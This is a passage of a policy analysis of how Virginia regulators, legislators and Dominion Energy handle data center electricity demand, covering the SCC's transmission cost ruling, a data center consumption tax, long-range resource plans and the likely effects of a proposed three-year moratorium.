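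The Piedmont Environmental Council had asked the SCC to make data centers pay for lines that directly serve their campuses. Its president, Chris Miller, called this the most immediate relief the commission could have given, but the GS-5 order didn't address it. The SCC also put off changing how it divides the cost of power plants until Dominion's next base rate review, in 2027. The Southern Environmental Law Center welcomed the "much stronger financial requirements" in GS-5 but said the existing method placed "far too high a burden" on households.

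E3, the consulting firm that advised JLARC, takes a more favorable view of the new terms. In a summary of work sponsored by the data center developer CloudHQ, E3 (2026) counts 25 utilities in 19 states with approved rates specifically for data centers, most of them from 2024 and 2025. It argues that under such rates a large customer can leave others no worse off, or better off, and gives the example of a 100 MW data center on GS-5. The $40 million case shows that this is possible, but E3 acknowledges that the result depends on how regulators divide costs and risks, which the SCC is still working out.

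The SCC's order also required Dominion to file, by February 2, 2026, its process for connecting large customers, so that the commission could examine the rules in a public case. Dominion had previously run its connection queue under rules the SCC had not formally approved. The commission suggested faster connections for data centers that are ready to build, are close to a power plant or can reduce their demand when necessary.

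### The case over transmission costs

In the summer of 2026, the SCC considered whether a data center should pay directly for the transmission projects it causes, a question it had left out of the GS-5 order. It did so in the annual case on Rider T1, the transmission charge on Dominion's bills. Dominion wanted to collect about $1.5 billion through the rider.

The critics proposed a "but-for" test. A data center would pay up front for anything Dominion would not have built without it, so the cost would never enter the total that all customers share. The conservation group, the SCC's own staff and Old Dominion Electric Cooperative supported the test, according to news coverage collected in *Governor Spanberger Calls on Data Centers to Pay for New Transmission Infrastructure* (Virginia Governor's Office, 2026). The cooperative had a direct interest because cooperatives pay for part of the transmission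 network in Dominion's zone.

Governor Spanberger joined them on July 9 through a filing by Josephus Allmond, her chief energy officer. State agencies under the governor often take part in utility cases, but governors rarely do. A group of Democratic legislators then wrote to the SCC in support. At the hearing on July 14, Allmond's deputy, Louise White, asked the commission to charge large customers for "any network or substation upgrades" that they alone had triggered. Her request could cover work on equipment that other customers also use, so it goes further than charging data centers for lines that serve nobody else.

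White also asked for a technical conference on transmission planning, including advanced conductors and other ways to increase the existing grid's capacity. That could help with Perry's other complaint, since a utility that can move more power along an existing route may need fewer new routes.

Perry also testified for the but-for test. Her bill on these costs, SB 339, had failed in the House earlier in the year, so the case gave her a second chance to put the question to the SCC. Andrew Boehnlein, a manager on the commission's staff, gave supporting testimony that data centers were the "single highest driver" of both Dominion's demand forecast and its transmission projects, according to News From The States' *SCC considers making data centers shoulder more of the cost of transmission* (2026). Dominion's 2024 long-range plan listed 203 transmission projects.

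The industry replied that data centers already pay the transmission costs the SCC assigns them. Amazon opposed mandatory direct charges, and Google wanted large customers to have the option of paying up front. Microsoft's lawyer argued that the SCC had not opened this case to change how it assigns costs, and that three months was too little time to examine a change.

Microsoft was only partly right about the scope. In November 2025 the SCC had told Dominion to propose other ways of dividing transmission costs in this filing, so the parties had notice that the method could change. But the SCC was addressing how to divide costs among customer classes, and it didn't mention charging individual customers for their own equipment. Microsoft's point about time was stronger. Michael Barber of the Piedmont Environmental Council, who was pleased with the result, also thought the SCC had gone about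 as far on direct charges as a 90-day case allowed.

A but-for test also has practical problems. If an area has 150 MW of spare transmission capacity and two data centers each ask for 100 MW, either could connect without a new line, but both could not. Under a strict test, the second applicant might have to pay for the whole line, although both add the same demand. The test works best for a substation or a short line with one user, and much less well for a 500 kV loop around a county.

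### What the SCC decided

On July 31, 2026, the SCC required new or expanding large customers to pay up front for "direct connect" facilities, the substations and lines that link them to the main transmission network. These customers will pay less than the full cost of the equipment because, according to TechInformed, Dominion must first subtract the transmission charges it expects to receive from them.

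The subtraction prevents a customer from paying for its connection twice, once up front and again through its monthly bill. But monthly transmission charges are also supposed to help pay for the shared network, and any money Dominion counts toward the customer's own substation doesn't go toward the lines everyone uses.

Even a mandatory policy could collect very little up front if Dominion counts many years of expected revenue toward the cost of a customer's connection. Suppose the connection for the 100 MW data center costs $60 million and its minimum transmission charges are $5.1 million a year. If the policy counts four years of revenue, the customer pays $39.6 million up front. If it counts all 14 years of the contract, expected revenue is $71.4 million and the customer pays nothing up front.

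The SCC postponed deciding who should pay for larger upgrades further up the network. One option is to charge GS-5 customers for them as a group, so the commission wouldn't have to decide which of several data centers had made a line necessary. The commission gave the Valley Link line from the Lynchburg area to Culpeper as an example of a project whose costs it could assign to GS-5, according to News From The States' *SCC orders Dominion to develop tariff to assign more transmission costs* (2026).

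Spanberger said the order made data centers pay "the full cost" of the transmission their developments require. That overstates the order's effect, because it covers only direct connections, allows the deduction for revenue, and excludes projects the SCC had already approved. Her office also said the order would save Virginians "hundreds of millions of dollars" but published no calculation. The figure is plausible as a total over many years, since Dominion plans at least $2.4 billion of transmission projects solely for data centers from 2024 to 2031. How much of that cost the policy shifts to data centers depends on which projects the SCC had already approved and how Dominion counts revenue.

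Households got a smaller immediate benefit from a separate change in how the SCC divides transmission costs among customer classes, which helped hold the typical increase to $0.94 a month. Utility Dive quotes the commission's finding that the adjustment for minimum demand lowers the household allocation factor by at most 2.84%. Dominion had already revised its estimate to $0.94 in June, partly because some customers were returning from competitive suppliers, so the SCC's change does not account for all of the smaller increase.

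Dominion had 90 days, until late October, to file the new policy, which the SCC will review in a separate case. Microsoft had until November to appeal the July order and had taken steps to keep that option open (DiGangi, 2026, *Microsoft ‘preserving its ability’ to challenge data center transmission costs decision*). Federal regulators are asking PJM and the other regional grid operators to justify their rules for large customers, but have left the protection of retail customers to the states. The SCC therefore still decides most of what households pay.

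### SB 253

The General Assembly strengthened the SCC's position in the 2026 session with SB 253. In May, Governor Spanberger signed legislation directing regulators to assign electricity costs to data centers (Paullin, 2026, *Virginia governor signs Dominion-backed bills. All eyes on regulators now*). As the article's title suggests, the effect on bills depends on how the SCC carries out that instruction.

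The change matters even though the SCC could already create rate classes and divide costs among them. A direction to assign costs is stronger than the invitation in the 2025 bill that Perry disowned. It should also make the commission's decisions easier to defend if a data center company appeals.

The final law is weaker than an earlier version, which could also have made data centers cover Dominion's capacity purchases. GS-5's minimum generation charge and the July ruling don't cover those purchases either, and the $5.52 a month that SCC staff thought households could save depends partly on them.

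Dominion backed the legislation, which lets the company spend up to $900,000 a mile on burying local distribution lines, so 100 miles could cost $90 million. The Virginia General Assembly (2026) set terms for recovering the cost of projects that Dominion proposes between July 2026 and March 2033, in a spring-session version of the text that takes up the governor's amendments. The projects involve neighborhood lines, not the high-voltage ones that Perry complains about. Buried lines suffer less storm damage, but households already pay $4.88 a month for the existing program, and more burial could offset part of what they gain from shifting other costs to data centers.

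In a 2026 bill, the Virginia General Assembly gave Dominion until July 15 to apply for the fuel-cost bonds that the State Corporation Commission approved in September. The bonds delay part of what households owe but don't shift any of it to data centers.

Spanberger signed other energy laws in 2026 that set stricter limits on backup generators, require demand flexibility programs and give local officials more tools to assess a data center's effects. These laws address some of the noise, fumes and planning problems that an SCC rate case can't.

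### The electricity consumption tax

Since July 1, 2026, data center operators have paid the state 1.1 cents for every kilowatt-hour they use. The tax covers facilities with at least one megawatt of capacity, whether they buy power from Dominion, a cooperative or a competitive supplier, or generate it themselves. Unlike GS-5, it applies to data centers served by cooperatives. A data center that draws a steady 100 MW would owe about $9.6 million a year.

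Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), the state can keep up to $600 million a year. The SCC refunds anything above that to the operators, after its own costs, in proportion to what each one paid. Data centers would reach the limit at an average demand of about 6.2 GW:

$600 million ÷ $0.011 = 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours

54.5 billion kilowatt-hours ÷ 8,760 hours = 6.2 GW

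Tax collections could pass the limit in the first or second year, because data centers in Dominion's zone drew 5.6 GW at the July 2025 peak and PJM expected them to draw 7.1 GW in summer 2026. After that, additional data centers would bring in no more money, and the effective tax per kilowatt-hour would fall.

| Average data center demand | Collected in a year | Refunded to operators | Tax after refund, per kWh |
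|---|---|---|---|
| 5 GW | $482 million | None | 1.10 cents |
| 8 GW | $771 million | $171 million | 0.86 cents |
| 10 GW | $964 million | $364 million | 0.68 cents |

None of this money goes directly toward lowering household electricity bills. The first $600 million goes into the state's general fund, which pays for schools, public employees and other services, and the rest goes back to data centers. According to the Virginia Governor's Office's *Governor Spanberger Statement on Passage of Virginia’s Budget* (2026), the same budget includes a credit for households and small businesses that is connected with the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI). RGGI is a program in which power plants in several states buy allowances for the carbon dioxide they emit. But the tax law doesn't set aside any money for that credit.

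The legislature could instead have divided $600 million equally among the about 3.4 million Virginia customers of Dominion and the cooperatives, giving each nearly $15 a month. That is more than the few dollars a month that data centers probably add to a household's bill. Virginians benefit from the revenue as taxpayers, but a family that uses a lot of electricity gets no extra help with its bill.

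Spanberger said the purpose of the electricity tax on data centers was to make them "pay their fair share", according to the Virginia Governor's Office's *Governor Spanberger Highlights First-of-Its-Kind Data Center Energy Consumption Tax in Politico Interview* (2026). Some earlier budget proposals would have repealed the sales tax exemption on data center equipment, but legislators compromised by keeping the exemption and taxing electricity instead, as Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026) explains. The tax ends on June 30, 2028, one year into Perry's proposed moratorium, unless the legislature extends it.

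### Proposals that did not become law

SB 619 would have come closest to giving Virginia a way to approve or reject new electricity demand. It would have required new loads of 90 MW or more to get a certificate from the SCC. The commission could then have considered each data center's demand, instead of taking it as given when a utility applies to build a line or power plant.

SCC review would have been narrower than SB843. The SCC could have approved a campus that brought its own generation and refused one that needed a new line through a neighborhood, while a moratorium would treat both the same. The review would also have excluded data centers below 90 MW, many of which are large enough for GS-5. Developers might have tried to split a campus into smaller projects to avoid review, unless the SCC counted everything on a contiguous site together, as it does for GS-5.

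Two House bills, HB155 and HB503, also failed to become law in 2026. With SB 619 and Perry's own SB 339, that left Virginia with new rules on costs, taxes and generators but no statewide review of whether the grid can serve a project before a county approves it. Perry's complaint about missing guardrails still holds on this point.

### The governor's alternative

In September 2026, Spanberger proposed data center measures that stop short of a moratorium. In July, she had said the consumption tax could be combined with longer-term standards for water use and backup generation. After the SCC's ruling that summer, she promised to work with legislators so that data center companies pay their share, meet strict environmental standards and listen to local communities.

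Spanberger and Perry want many of the same protections, and they took the same side in the transmission case. They disagree mainly about timing. Spanberger would let Virginia keep approving data centers while the SCC and the legislature finish the rules, which protects the state's revenue and its reputation with investors. But projects approved in the meantime could get the older, weaker terms, as transmission lines that the SCC approved before July 2026 already did. Perry would stop new approvals first, including for companies willing to pay their full cost.

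## Does Virginia already have a plan for this growth?

Virginia has two long-range plans for electricity, and both assume that demand will roughly double. The Virginia Energy Plan is the governor's ten-year strategy for the whole state. In its integrated resource plan (IRP), Dominion forecasts its customers' demand and lists the plants and power purchases it would use to meet that demand. Neither plan limits how many data centers can connect to the grid.

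### What force the plans have

State law requires a new Energy Plan every four years. The Virginia Department of Energy prepares it in consultation with the SCC, the DEQ and others (Office of the Governor of Virginia, *Governor Spanberger Seeks Public Input for 2026 Virginia Energy Plan*, 2026). The plan must cover energy costs, the adequacy of supply and the siting of projects, and it must identify ten years of actions toward a net-zero carbon economy by 2045. It guides state policy, but it doesn't approve power plants or stop counties from approving data centers.

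An IRP has more legal weight. Under the Code of Virginia's *Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning*, the Virginia State Corporation Commission (SCC) reviews it in a public case and has nine months to decide whether it is reasonable and in the public interest. But when the SCC accepted Dominion's 2024 plan in July 2025, it stressed that it was not approving the "magnitude or specifics" of the company's future spending. Dominion still needs permission for each project. Potomac Local News' *Dominion proposes largest-ever solar and storage increase* (2026) reported one such request on December 3, for 2,800 MW of solar and storage.

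### The 2026 Virginia Energy Plan

Governor Spanberger released Virginia's latest Energy Plan on October 1, 2026, 12 days before Perry released her draft of SB843. The plan's main projection, reported in *Gov. Spanberger unveils Virginia Energy Plan as power demand set to spike* (Thompson, 2026), is a 98% increase in the state's electricity demand by 2050, or about 2.9% a year. PJM forecasts faster growth for the Dominion zone, partly because the statewide figure includes areas where planners expect few data centers.

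Virginia Energy's staff tested several levels of demand, according to *Spanberger Unveils 2026 Virginia Energy Plan Backed by First-Ever System Modeling* (2026). They mainly use a program called PLEXOS, according to slides published by NASEO, the national association of state energy offices. Dominion uses it too. The user enters a demand forecast, the cost of each kind of plant and any limits on what utilities can build, and the program looks for the cheapest mix that meets the demand. Because demand is an input, PLEXOS can compare ways of serving 30 GW of data centers but can't determine whether Virginia should want that many.

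Virginia Energy (2026) modeled four main pathways to a net-zero power system by 2050. They differ in how much they rely on rooftop solar and batteries, nuclear plants in Virginia, and power from other states, and in whether they limit solar or rule out new gas plants. Offshore wind ranges from 2.6 to 9.7 GW across the scenarios, and advanced nuclear from 1 to 5.8 GW. The low end for wind is about the size of the farm Dominion is already building off Virginia Beach, and the high end would require nearly three more farms of that size. The department did not choose among the pathways.

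The department's data center strategy would make data centers pay the "incremental costs" they cause in generation, transmission and distribution. This is close to Clean Virginia's position and stricter than the industry's. The department also wants large data centers to show, before they connect, that they can cut their demand in a grid emergency, and it wants to limit new on-site gas plants.

Virginia Energy recommends adjusting minimum generation charges so that they don't penalize companies that bring their own clean power. That could weaken the charge in GS-5, which new data centers must pay even if they buy their power elsewhere. A company that pays for a new solar and battery project can fairly object to also paying for Dominion plants it doesn't use. But if that project falls short on a freezing morning, Dominion may have to cover the gap, and other customers would pay to keep the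 spare plants ready. A lower charge would be safe only for supply that can deliver when the grid is under strain.

The department wants transmission planners to consider ways to carry more power on existing lines, such as advanced conductors, before they approve new supplemental projects. This could spare some landowners a new line, but supplemental projects made up only about a fifth of the spending in PJM's 2025 plan for Virginia.

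The plan's affordability measures go beyond data centers. About 17% of Virginia households, more than 550,000, spend over 6% of their income on electricity, and the department wants to help more of them insulate their homes and replace old heating equipment. It also wants to end the extra 0.5 percentage points of return that utilities earn on shareholders' investment for belonging to PJM. This would save customers about $5 million a year before taxes for every $1 billion of investment that earns the extra return.

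### What would need a new law

Many of the recommendations need action by regulators, utilities, local governments or the General Assembly. Existing laws and SCC orders give a reasonable idea of who could carry out each one.

| Recommendation | Who could carry it out |
|---|---|
| Charge data centers for the costs they add | The SCC, which already has the power |
| Require flexible demand before connection | The SCC in part, under the 2026 laws; a rule for every large data center may need a new law |
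| Change the minimum generation charge | The SCC, by amending GS-5 |
| Count new nuclear and geothermal plants toward the renewable target | The General Assembly |
| Have the state run the bidding for new solar and storage | Probably the General Assembly, because state law sets utility ownership requirements |
| Remove the PJM bonus | Probably the General Assembly and federal regulators |

The SCC can therefore take most of the measures that would most directly affect household bills, and it has begun work on several. In the survey for the plan, about 64% of the people who wrote comments mentioned data centers, more than mentioned any other issue. The department has responded with conditions on how data centers connect and what they pay, but it has not proposed limiting their total demand.

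### What Dominion would build

Dominion filed its newest integrated resource plan (IRP) on October 15, 2026, two days after Perry released her draft. The plan includes nearly 9 GW of new gas plants, more than Dominion's entire current gas fleet in Virginia, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Dominion Talks Batteries, Plans 9 GW of Gas; Merger Nears Showdown* (2026). That equals more than nine plants the size of the one in Chesterfield.

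In its October 2025 update, Dominion planned 33.4 GW of new capacity, about a quarter of it (roughly 8.4 GW) from gas. A company spokesperson said this was 40% more gas than in the 2024 plan (Andrews, 2025, *Dominion plans more natural gas, solar in 20-year forecast*).

The 2025 update compared the company's preferred plan with one that closes its carbon-emitting plants by 2045. The Virginia State Corporation Commission reported the totals and the bills for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month. The solar and storage figures come from *Dominion Says VCEA Compliance Means Many New Nukes* in Bacon's Rebellion.

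| | Preferred plan | Plan that closes the plants by 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| New capacity | 33.4 GW | 48.3 GW |
| New solar | 17.5 GW | 19.75 GW |
| New storage | 2 GW | More than 9 GW |
| Construction cost | $91.8 billion | $270.4 billion |
| Monthly bill in 2035 | $255.72 | $289.26 |
| Monthly bill in 2045 | $268.65 | $375.58 |

Andrews reports that Dominion expects demand to grow by about 5% a year and to double by 2045. These figures are inconsistent, because 5% annual growth would multiply demand by about 2.7 over 20 years, while doubling requires only 3.5% a year. The difference matters because the plan costs $91.8 billion.

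Some of the new plants would replace purchased power rather than serve growth. Dominion buys about 20% of its power from others and wants to reduce that to 4% by 2045. As Dominion argues, owning more plants would protect customers from PJM's prices, but it would also raise the company's profits. The case for building depends partly on Dominion's forecast of capacity prices in PJM's auctions. In its July 2025 order, the SCC expressed concern about the accuracy of that "ever-increasing" forecast.

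### Why one forecast is $255 and another is $308

Dominion's preferred plan would raise the typical bill by 60% between October 2025 and 2035, from $159.57 to about $255. Using the SCC's method, the 2035 bill would be $308, according to WHRO's *Dominion long-range projections show major energy growth*. In 2045, the bill would be $268 by Dominion's method and $381 by the SCC's.

The gap appears to come mainly from assumptions about who will pay. Dominion spokesman Aaron Ruby defended the lower figures, saying regulators change the division of costs every two years and have been moving costs away from households. He said data centers now pay a 10% larger share of transmission costs than they did five years ago. If Dominion assumes this shift will continue, its estimates have households paying a shrinking share of a growing total. A method that keeps their share closer to today's gives a higher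 estimate of their bills.

Dominion's figure for 2035 is 17% below the SCC's. If the division of costs explained the whole gap, a household share of, for example, 50% under the SCC's method would have to fall to roughly 41% under Dominion's in 2035, and to roughly 35% by 2045.

A shift like that is plausible if data centers grow as fast as PJM expects, since each class's share depends on its use. But the lower forecast then relies, for 20 years, on data centers arriving and the SCC continuing to move costs onto them. If Dominion builds the plants and the customers don't come, bills could end up nearer the higher figure. By 2045, the choice of billing method changes the forecast by about $112 a month, and closing the gas plants changes it by $107 in Dominion's own figures.

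Neither forecast is precise. Before July 2025, Dominion's bill projections did not have to include changes in base rates, which made up almost half of the typical bill that month. The SCC ordered the company to include them in future plans, even if that introduced some "imprecision". Part of the projected increase is probably inflation. Inflation of 2% a year would alone raise a bill of $159.57 to about $195 by 2035.

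The 2026 plan seems to imply a bill increase similar to the $109 implied by the preferred plan from 2025. *Data center demand surges* (Locke, 2026) reports that bills could rise by more than $100 over 20 years as data center demand grows. The typical bill had already passed $180 by July 2026, so a similar increase now would start from a higher level.

### The plan without data center growth

None of these projections shows how much of the increase is due to data centers. To find out, the SCC ordered Dominion in October 2024 to rerun its model without projected data center growth. Dominion had to use updated capacity prices and rerun both its cheapest plan and at least one plan that complied with the Virginia Clean Economy Act. It also had to mark each planned transmission project caused mainly by data center growth.

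Dominion filed the extra modeling that November. This was the right comparison to ask for, because the same company would use the same software and cost assumptions to produce one plan with the growth and one without. But when the SCC accepted the 2024 plan, it did not discuss the results or quantify the difference in its order.

In its later figures, Dominion expects demand from its data center customers to rise by 12.6 GW between 2025 and 2046. All the new gas plants, small nuclear reactors and batteries in its 2025 preferred plan total about 12.4 GW. Without that growth, Dominion would need far fewer plants that can run on demand. It would still build some to replace old plants and purchased power, and would still have to meet the state's renewable energy targets.

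Bills would not fall in the same proportion, because data centers also pay for the system. JLARC's highest estimate of what data center growth would add to bills by 2040 is $37 a month in 2024 dollars. With 2% inflation, that is about $51, roughly half of the increase Dominion projects over 20 years. JLARC's lower-growth scenario adds much less. Data center growth therefore probably accounts for a large part of the projected increase, but not most of it.

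The July 2025 order did not expressly require the same comparison in future plans, but Dominion must list data center demand separately. The SCC's staff can also ask for up to three model runs of their own, and one could repeat the comparison using current prices in time for the SCC's decision on the 2026 plan in July 2027.

### The 2045 deadline

The 2020 Virginia Clean Economy Act requires Dominion to close its carbon-emitting power plants by 2045. Natural gas accounts for half of Virginia's installed capacity, according to PJM, and Dominion plans to add more. Under the company's preferred 2025 plan, gas and steam plants would still make up 33% of its capacity in 2045.

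Dominion can say that this plan complies with the Act because the law lets a utility ask the SCC for permission to keep a plant open if closing it would threaten reliability. The preferred plan in effect assumes that the SCC will grant that permission for a third of the fleet. Canary Media's *Virginia kept its climate law. Dominion sees a loophole* describes Dominion's proposed 3 GW gas plant for data centers as a test of the law's limits.

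The deadline also affects what customers pay for a new gas plant. Dominion estimates that its Chesterfield plant will cost $1.47 billion before financing, according to a Virginia State Corporation Commission order. Customers would pay about $46 million a year, plus financing and fuel, if that cost were spread evenly over 32 years. If the plant opened in 2029 and closed in 2045, they would have to pay about $92 million a year or keep paying after it closed. Once Dominion has built the plant, this cost becomes an argument for keeping it open after 2045.

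In its 2025 update, Dominion wrote that it "does not see a viable path" to closing all these plants by 2045. Its alternative would need two new 2.2 GW nuclear stations and cost nearly three times as much as the preferred plan. The difference in monthly bills grows from $34 in 2035 to $107 in 2045. This late increase may explain why JLARC's consultants, whose estimates stop at 2040, found that the Act added at most $4 a month.

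Virginia Energy used the same kind of model and reached a more hopeful conclusion. Its four pathways have until 2050 to reach net zero, and they assume that home batteries, smart thermostats and other small resources controlled as a group could supply up to 10 GW by 2045. Dominion also limits how much solar and storage its model can add each year. The SCC accepted those limits for the 2024 plan, which allowed 350 MW of batteries a year, more than ten times what developers added across all of PJM in 2024. Limits based on that record may be too strict if storage construction has sped up since then.

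In her letter introducing the Energy Plan, Governor Spanberger disputed the idea that Virginia could save money by abandoning the Act and leaving the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative. She cited modeling in which doing so would nearly double carbon emissions over two decades and cost Virginians $145 billion in health impacts. Those costs are a good reason to keep the law, but they don't appear on electricity bills, so bills could still be lower without it.

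### HB 892 and the next round of plans

HB 892, which became law in April 2026, changed what a utility's integrated resource plan must contain. *An Act to amend and reenact § 56-598* (Virginia General Assembly, 2026) requires the utility to forecast how it will comply with the state's renewable energy targets. The forecast must leave out the obligations of customers who buy from competitive suppliers and of large companies that arrange their own renewable power under a special provision of the law.

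This could make a big difference where data centers use those arrangements. Suppose a utility delivers 100 million megawatt-hours a year and the renewable target is 40%. If customers using 20 million of those megawatt-hours are excluded from its obligation, the utility needs 32 million megawatt-hours of renewable energy rather than 40 million. Without this adjustment, a plan would include too many solar farms and overstate household bills.

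HB 892 also gives the SCC until March 1, 2027, to start investigating the demand forecasts that utilities and cooperatives send to PJM. The commission will examine the data and methods, look for duplicate projects, and check whether the forecasts reflect customers' financial commitments. It can hire an outside expert to try to reproduce the results, which would give the state a more independent check than it has now.

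The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to amend and reenact §§ 56-597, 56-598, and 56-599* (2026), also known as SB 249, went further as part of a broader rewrite of the planning law. Dominion must file its first plan under the new rules by October 15, 2027, and then every three years, with annual updates.

The new plans will cover 20 years and include transmission and local lines as well as power plants. If Dominion expects to build new lines, it must explain why technology that gets more from existing ones isn't enough. Its preferred plan must also meet the Clean Economy Act's rules on closing plants. The law allows cheaper plans that depend on the reliability exception, but only for comparison. So it seems Dominion can't offer another preferred plan like its 2025 one unless it persuades the SCC that the exception counts as compliance.

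### Who decides how much demand to accept?

No public body in Virginia decides how much data center demand the state should accept. Counties approve buildings one at a time, and the SCC requires Dominion to plan for PJM's forecast of the resulting demand, minus savings from energy efficiency programs. The IRP that the commission reviews already includes that demand.

The public can't change the demand forecast there either. Dominion Energy's *IRP Modeling Meeting 3* (2026), a set of slides for a June 2026 meeting, lists limits on imports and construction as things outside groups could change in a scenario of their own, but the demand forecast as fixed. The new law may loosen this a little by giving outside groups access to the modeling software and requiring at least three scenarios for capacity, supply and demand. A future plan could then include a case with fewer data centers, though Dominion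 would still have a duty to serve any that came.

The IRP law also covers only investor-owned utilities, so cooperatives don't have to file these plans, although they are likely to serve a growing share of the state's data centers. The HB 892 investigation will include cooperatives, but it will test whether forecasts are accurate, so the SCC could find a 35 GW forecast accurate without considering whether reaching 35 GW is a good idea.

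The duty to serve protects customers from a monopoly that might otherwise refuse them, and it spares the regulator from having to judge whether a data center deserves power more than a factory or a hospital. Virginia also had little need to choose among customers before 2020, while total demand was flat. SB 619 would have let the SCC turn down individual large projects, but it set no overall limit. Gonzalez and Wilson want the state to "pace data center development in Virginia responsibly", but no state agency currently has clear authority to do so.

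## What would a three-year pause change?

A pause on approvals from July 2027 to July 2030 would do little to slow growth in Virginia's electricity demand before 2030, because developers would still be finishing and filling data centers that already had permits. The effect would be larger in the early 2030s, when the projects blocked by the pause would otherwise have opened.

### Demand by 2030

After a county approves a site plan, the developer still has to build the data center, and Dominion typically delivers power about three years after it orders the equipment. The data center then takes several more years to fill with computers. Most projects that missed the July 2027 deadline would therefore have drawn little or no power by the summer of 2030 even without the pause.

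A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. PJM expects data centers in the Dominion zone to draw 13.9 GW in summer 2030. Suppose the data centers that connect each year will eventually draw 1.7 GW, which matches PJM's forecast growth, and that they fill evenly over PJM's default of three years. If the pause prevents all new connections for the last *y* years before summer 2030 (up to three), then

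demand avoided = 1.7 GW × y² ÷ 6

The newest data centers would have been the emptiest, so losing one year of connections removes only a ninth as much demand as losing three years.

| When the pause starts to prevent connections | Demand avoided in summer 2030 | Remaining demand |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2029 | 0.3 GW | 13.6 GW |
| Mid-2028 | 1.1 GW | 12.8 GW |
| July 2027 | 2.6 GW | 11.3 GW |

The first row best fits a pause on site plans and permits, since few projects could go from approval to receiving power in under two years. The last row fits the strictest reading of SB843, under which even finished buildings could not connect. Data centers would still draw twice as much power in 2030 as they did in July 2025.

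Dominion's contracts support the same conclusion. Customers had signed service agreements for more than 12 GW by October 2026. If they use 70% of that, they will draw 8.4 GW, more than double what Dominion's data center customers drew at the 2025 peak. Adding projects under construction letters would bring the total closer to 20 GW of capacity, or 14 GW of demand at the same 70% rate. Dominion doesn't expect its data center customers to draw much more than that until the 2040s.

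A customer with a Dominion contract still needs a building permit. The customer may have a service agreement for a whole campus but site plans for only the first few buildings, and the pause would hold up the rest. It would also stop many of the projects that have only an engineering letter. Projects at that stage make up most of the 54.9 GW in the headlines, but developers would probably have dropped a lot of them anyway.

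The pause could also have less effect than the table suggests, because developers would have months to prepare. Potomac Local News reported in October that Stafford County had moved to November 18 its planning commission hearings on a data center proposal along Kings Highway. If that proposal needs both a zoning change and a site plan, the developer would have a strong reason to get both by June 30, 2027. Other developers would hurry too. Companies that couldn't get new sites might also fill their existing ones faster, since many have contracted for far more power than they use.

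The difference would be larger by the mid-2030s. If new connections stopped from mid-2029 to mid-2032, demand would be about 5.1 GW lower once the later buildings filled. That would reduce PJM's 2035 forecast from 22.4 GW to about 17.3 GW, roughly what PJM now expects for 2032. The difference would shrink if developers built faster after 2030 to catch up.

### Which lines would Virginia still need?

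The pause would come too late to stop the new lines in Loudoun. Dominion needs the Aspen–Golden and Golden–Mars lines by June 2028, and even the strictest reading of SB843 would remove only about 0.3 GW from the 10.6 GW that PJM expects data centers to draw that summer. Vicky Hu's appeal could still change the Golden–Mars route, which would put a 165-foot pole in her backyard.

The pause's effect on the Joshua Falls–Yeat line is less certain. The SCC expects to rule on the line around the time the pause would begin. SB843 wouldn't block it, because the line would not "solely serve" data centers. But PJM retests its plans every year, and 5 GW less demand in the mid-2030s might let it postpone the line or choose something smaller. A temporary pause is a weak reason to cancel the line, since transmission lines last for decades and the demand could return after 2030.

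The pause would most clearly affect short lines and substations for individual data centers. Dominion planned at least 88 transmission projects solely for data centers from 2024 to 2031. The company has already built or won approval for some, but a data center that can't get its site plan approved doesn't need a line. SB843 would therefore help people who live near future campuses more than those already fighting a line.

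### Why capacity prices would respond only in part

PJM sets capacity prices so far ahead that households couldn't benefit for most of the pause. The July 2026 auction set the price through May 2029, and the next auction, scheduled for December 2026, covers the year through May 2030. If PJM keeps to that schedule, SB843 could first affect the main auction price for the year starting in June 2030, a month before the pause ends.

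The effect would then depend on how short of power plants the region was. PJM would have needed about 7.3 GW less peak demand to meet its target in the July auction. Removing 2.6 GW would have closed only about a third of that gap, and removing 0.3 GW would hardly have mattered. If regulators extend the price cap and the smaller shortage is still large enough to keep the price at the cap, the price won't fall. Without a cap, less demand in Virginia should lower the price at least a little.

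Projects could also move to Maryland, Pennsylvania or Ohio, which PJM also serves. If Virginia lost 5 GW of future demand and 3 GW of it went to those states, the demand that PJM's power plants must meet would fall by only 2 GW. The relocated data centers would still help raise the price Virginia households pay. A project that went to Texas or New York would take its demand out of PJM's market.

Virginia could benefit even if data centers moved elsewhere in the region. When the lines into the Dominion zone are full, the zone's capacity price can rise above the price elsewhere, as it did in 2025/26. Less demand inside the zone makes that less likely and could also reduce the need for lines that bring in power from other states.

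### Which household costs could a pause avoid?

| Cost | Already committed, or likely to be by July 2027 | What a pause could still reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates | Increases of $11.24 a month in January 2026 and $2.36 in January 2027 | Part of later increases |
| PJM capacity | Auction prices through May 2030 | Part of the price after that |
| Transmission | The Loudoun lines and other approved projects | New connections, and perhaps some regional lines |
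| Power plants | The Chesterfield gas plant, unless a legal challenge succeeds | Some of the nearly 9 GW of gas plants in Dominion's 2026 plan |
| Unpaid fuel costs | $1 billion in bonds | Nothing |

Data centers caused only part of the costs in the middle column, but a pause can't undo any of them. Customers will still be paying for the Loudoun lines, for example, long after 2030.

The largest possible savings come from power plants that Dominion has not yet started. JLARC's consultants estimate that meeting half of the forecast demand instead of all of it would save a typical household roughly $20 a month by 2040. A three-year delay is a much smaller change, removing about 30% of the data center growth PJM expects between 2025 and 2035. The savings would fade if data centers later caught up.

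ArcaMax quotes Chris Miller of the Piedmont Environmental Council as saying the state would need $400 billion to $500 billion of infrastructure to support data centers. That estimate looks too high because it rests on his forecast that the system will triple. By comparison, Dominion's preferred plan from 2025 would cost $91.8 billion.

### The case for waiting

Pause to Protect Virginia, a campaign for a moratorium, wants no new data center approvals until the state has rules to protect communities, electricity customers, air, water and land. Its demands include public hearings for all larger projects and new grid reliability standards. It also wants the industry to compensate communities that host transmission lines built mainly for data centers.

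A three-year pause would help most with transmission lines. The Loudoun loop should be finished by summer 2028, so by 2030 Dominion would have two years of experience running it. The pause would help less with power plants. Developers could add solar farms and batteries within three years, but large gas plants often take longer and new nuclear plants certainly would, so PJM's shortage could easily outlast the pause.

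Unsettled cost rules give supporters a good case for a pause, but a weaker case for one lasting three years. A project approved before the rules are settled could lock in weaker terms. The SCC is already working on direct connection charges, and in 2027 it is due to review Dominion's base rates, start investigating demand forecasts and rule on the company's latest long-range plan. It could plausibly settle most of this by the end of 2028, although appeals might take longer.

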